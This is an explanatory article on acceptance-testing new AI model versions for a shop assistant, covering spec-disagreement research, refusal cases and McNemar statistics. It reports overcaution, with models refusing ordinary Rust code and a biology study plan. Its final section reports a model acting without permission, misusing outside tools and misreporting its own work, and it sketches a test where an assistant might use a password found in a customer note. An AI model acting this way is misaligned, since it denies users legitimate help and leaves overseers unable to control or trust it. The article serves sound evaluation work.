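As expected, at least one model fails more often when the replies differ widely. The last row is more informative, because if five models give quite different answers and all of them break the rules, the rules may not allow any acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found requests where this seemed to be the case. For example, when a user asks for risky information that might have a research use, refusing can break the rule to assume good intentions, while helping can break the safety rules.

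The rates depend heavily on the judges. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the replies it checked, while o3 flagged 35.5%. Among the requests with the highest disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. Some of these failures may therefore reflect strict judging or unclear wording rather than a contradiction in the rules.

Disagreement between models also doesn't reveal every problem. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because the Model Spec asks models to present views from across the range of opinion, though the refusals apparently came from its rules on factual accuracy. The models also all refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves and others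 offered no alternative, but the judges passed every reply.

### Written rules and models from one developer

An operator's system prompt can contain the same kind of conflict. If the shop tells its assistant to be generous with refunds and to protect the shop's margins, one version may refund a late parcel while the next offers a voucher. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt. The shop could adapt the stress test by sending difficult requests to several models and noting where their responses disagree. It could then add a rule or an example to the prompt to settle each case.

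Changing to another model from the same developer doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. On 77% of the requests, some OpenAI models passed and others failed (last column of the table). The researchers chose requests that produced high disagreement, so the figure would be lower in ordinary use. It still shows that models trained on the same rules can apply them differently.

A larger model isn't always the safer replacement either. When a user asked for ordinary code using Rust's "unsafe" feature, larger models refused and smaller ones helped. Claude 4 Opus also refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of refusal to a safety classifier Anthropic had added to the model, a difference that a team would miss if it compared only the models' training.

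Models from one developer may also be poor at catching each other's mistakes. On 82.1% of requests, at least one of the five OpenAI models failed, and on 5.1% all five did. If the models had equal failure rates and failed independently, each would have to fail on about 29% of requests to produce the 82.1% figure, and all five would fail together on only 0.2%. Their shared training could explain the difference, but so could requests that are hard for any model. The researchers checked compliance only for OpenAI's models, so the results can't separate these explanations.

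All 12 models are now old, and the rules date from April 2025. The percentages may not hold for current models.

### An acceptance test for a new version

Before the shop replaces its model, it should run an acceptance test, a set of checks the new version must pass. The test should include real customer requests, requests that conflict with the system prompt, and requests that have gone wrong before. The shop should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any replies. It should run both versions with the system prompt it intends to use.

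A small test can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails 2% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent trials is

$$0.98^{100}\approx 0.13$$

Jalal-Kamali reports the same result as an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure. The shop would need 149 trials to raise that chance to 95%. If it sees no failures in $n$ trials, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$, which is 3% for 100 trials and 1% for 300.

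Now suppose the shop sends the same 300 requests to both versions.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 246 | 24 | 270 |
| Old version fails | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 255 | 45 | 300 |

The pass rate falls from 90% to 85%, but the outcome changes on 33 requests, or 11%. The 267 requests with the same outcome don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 33 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 9:

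$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{33}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{33}\approx 0.014$$

So the new version is probably worse on requests like these. A standard test comparing 270 passes with 255 would ignore that both versions answered the same requests. It would give a p-value of about 0.06, and the shop might have dismissed the drop as chance.

The size of the drop is uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 8.7 percentage points. If the shop can accept a drop of at most two points, it should write that down before testing and require the whole interval to fall within that limit. A p-value above 0.05 wouldn't be enough to approve the new version, because a test with too few requests can miss a real decline.

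McNemar's test also doesn't detect changes that cancel out. If 24 requests newly failed and 24 newly passed, the pass rate would stay the same and the p-value would be 1, although 16% of the outcomes had changed. Customers who had relied on the 24 answers that now failed would still notice.

Some of these changes may be sampling noise, since the same model can produce different outputs for the same request. The shop can run the old version twice to see how many outcomes change without an update. It can then send each of the 33 requests to both versions another ten times to find out which failures are really new.

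### Staying within authorised scope

A model that can act as well as write needs a separate test of whether it does only what the user has authorised. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and at times failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

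Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" and better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task runs into friction. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have scored higher than its predecessor on an acceptance test that measured only writing quality and completed tasks, because of the same persistence that made it unsafe.

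OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI said the new model's documents and spreadsheets followed users' directions more closely, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing its work. The two performed similarly on most other alignment tests. A new version can therefore get better at following directions about a document's format while getting worse at reporting honestly on its work.

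OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has separate groups of tests for whether the model obeys restrictions, such as warnings, and whether it deceives users, including when its search tool is broken.

The shop could build a small version of this. Suppose its assistant can look up orders and issue refunds. In 100 test tasks, the customer is entitled to a refund and asks for one. In another 100, the customer asks only whether a parcel would qualify, so the assistant should answer without issuing anything. The results might look like this:

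| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Issued a refund when it should | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Issued a refund nobody had asked for | 1 of 100 | 7 of 100 |

The new version is better if judged by the first row alone. The shop needs to check both rows, because an assistant that never issued a refund would score perfectly on the second.

Some of the tasks should include an obstacle, because a persistent model is most likely to overstep when it is blocked. For example, the refund tool might return an error while a note in the customer's file contains an employee's password. The shop should score these tasks from the log of what the assistant did, because the assistant's own summary may not mention that it used the password.

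Even if the assistant issues no unauthorised refunds in 300 tasks, the true rate could be as high as 1%, or 100 in every 10,000 similar requests. The shop should therefore also set limits on what the assistant can do that will still apply when the next version arrives. For instance, the refund tool could require an employee's approval above a certain amount.
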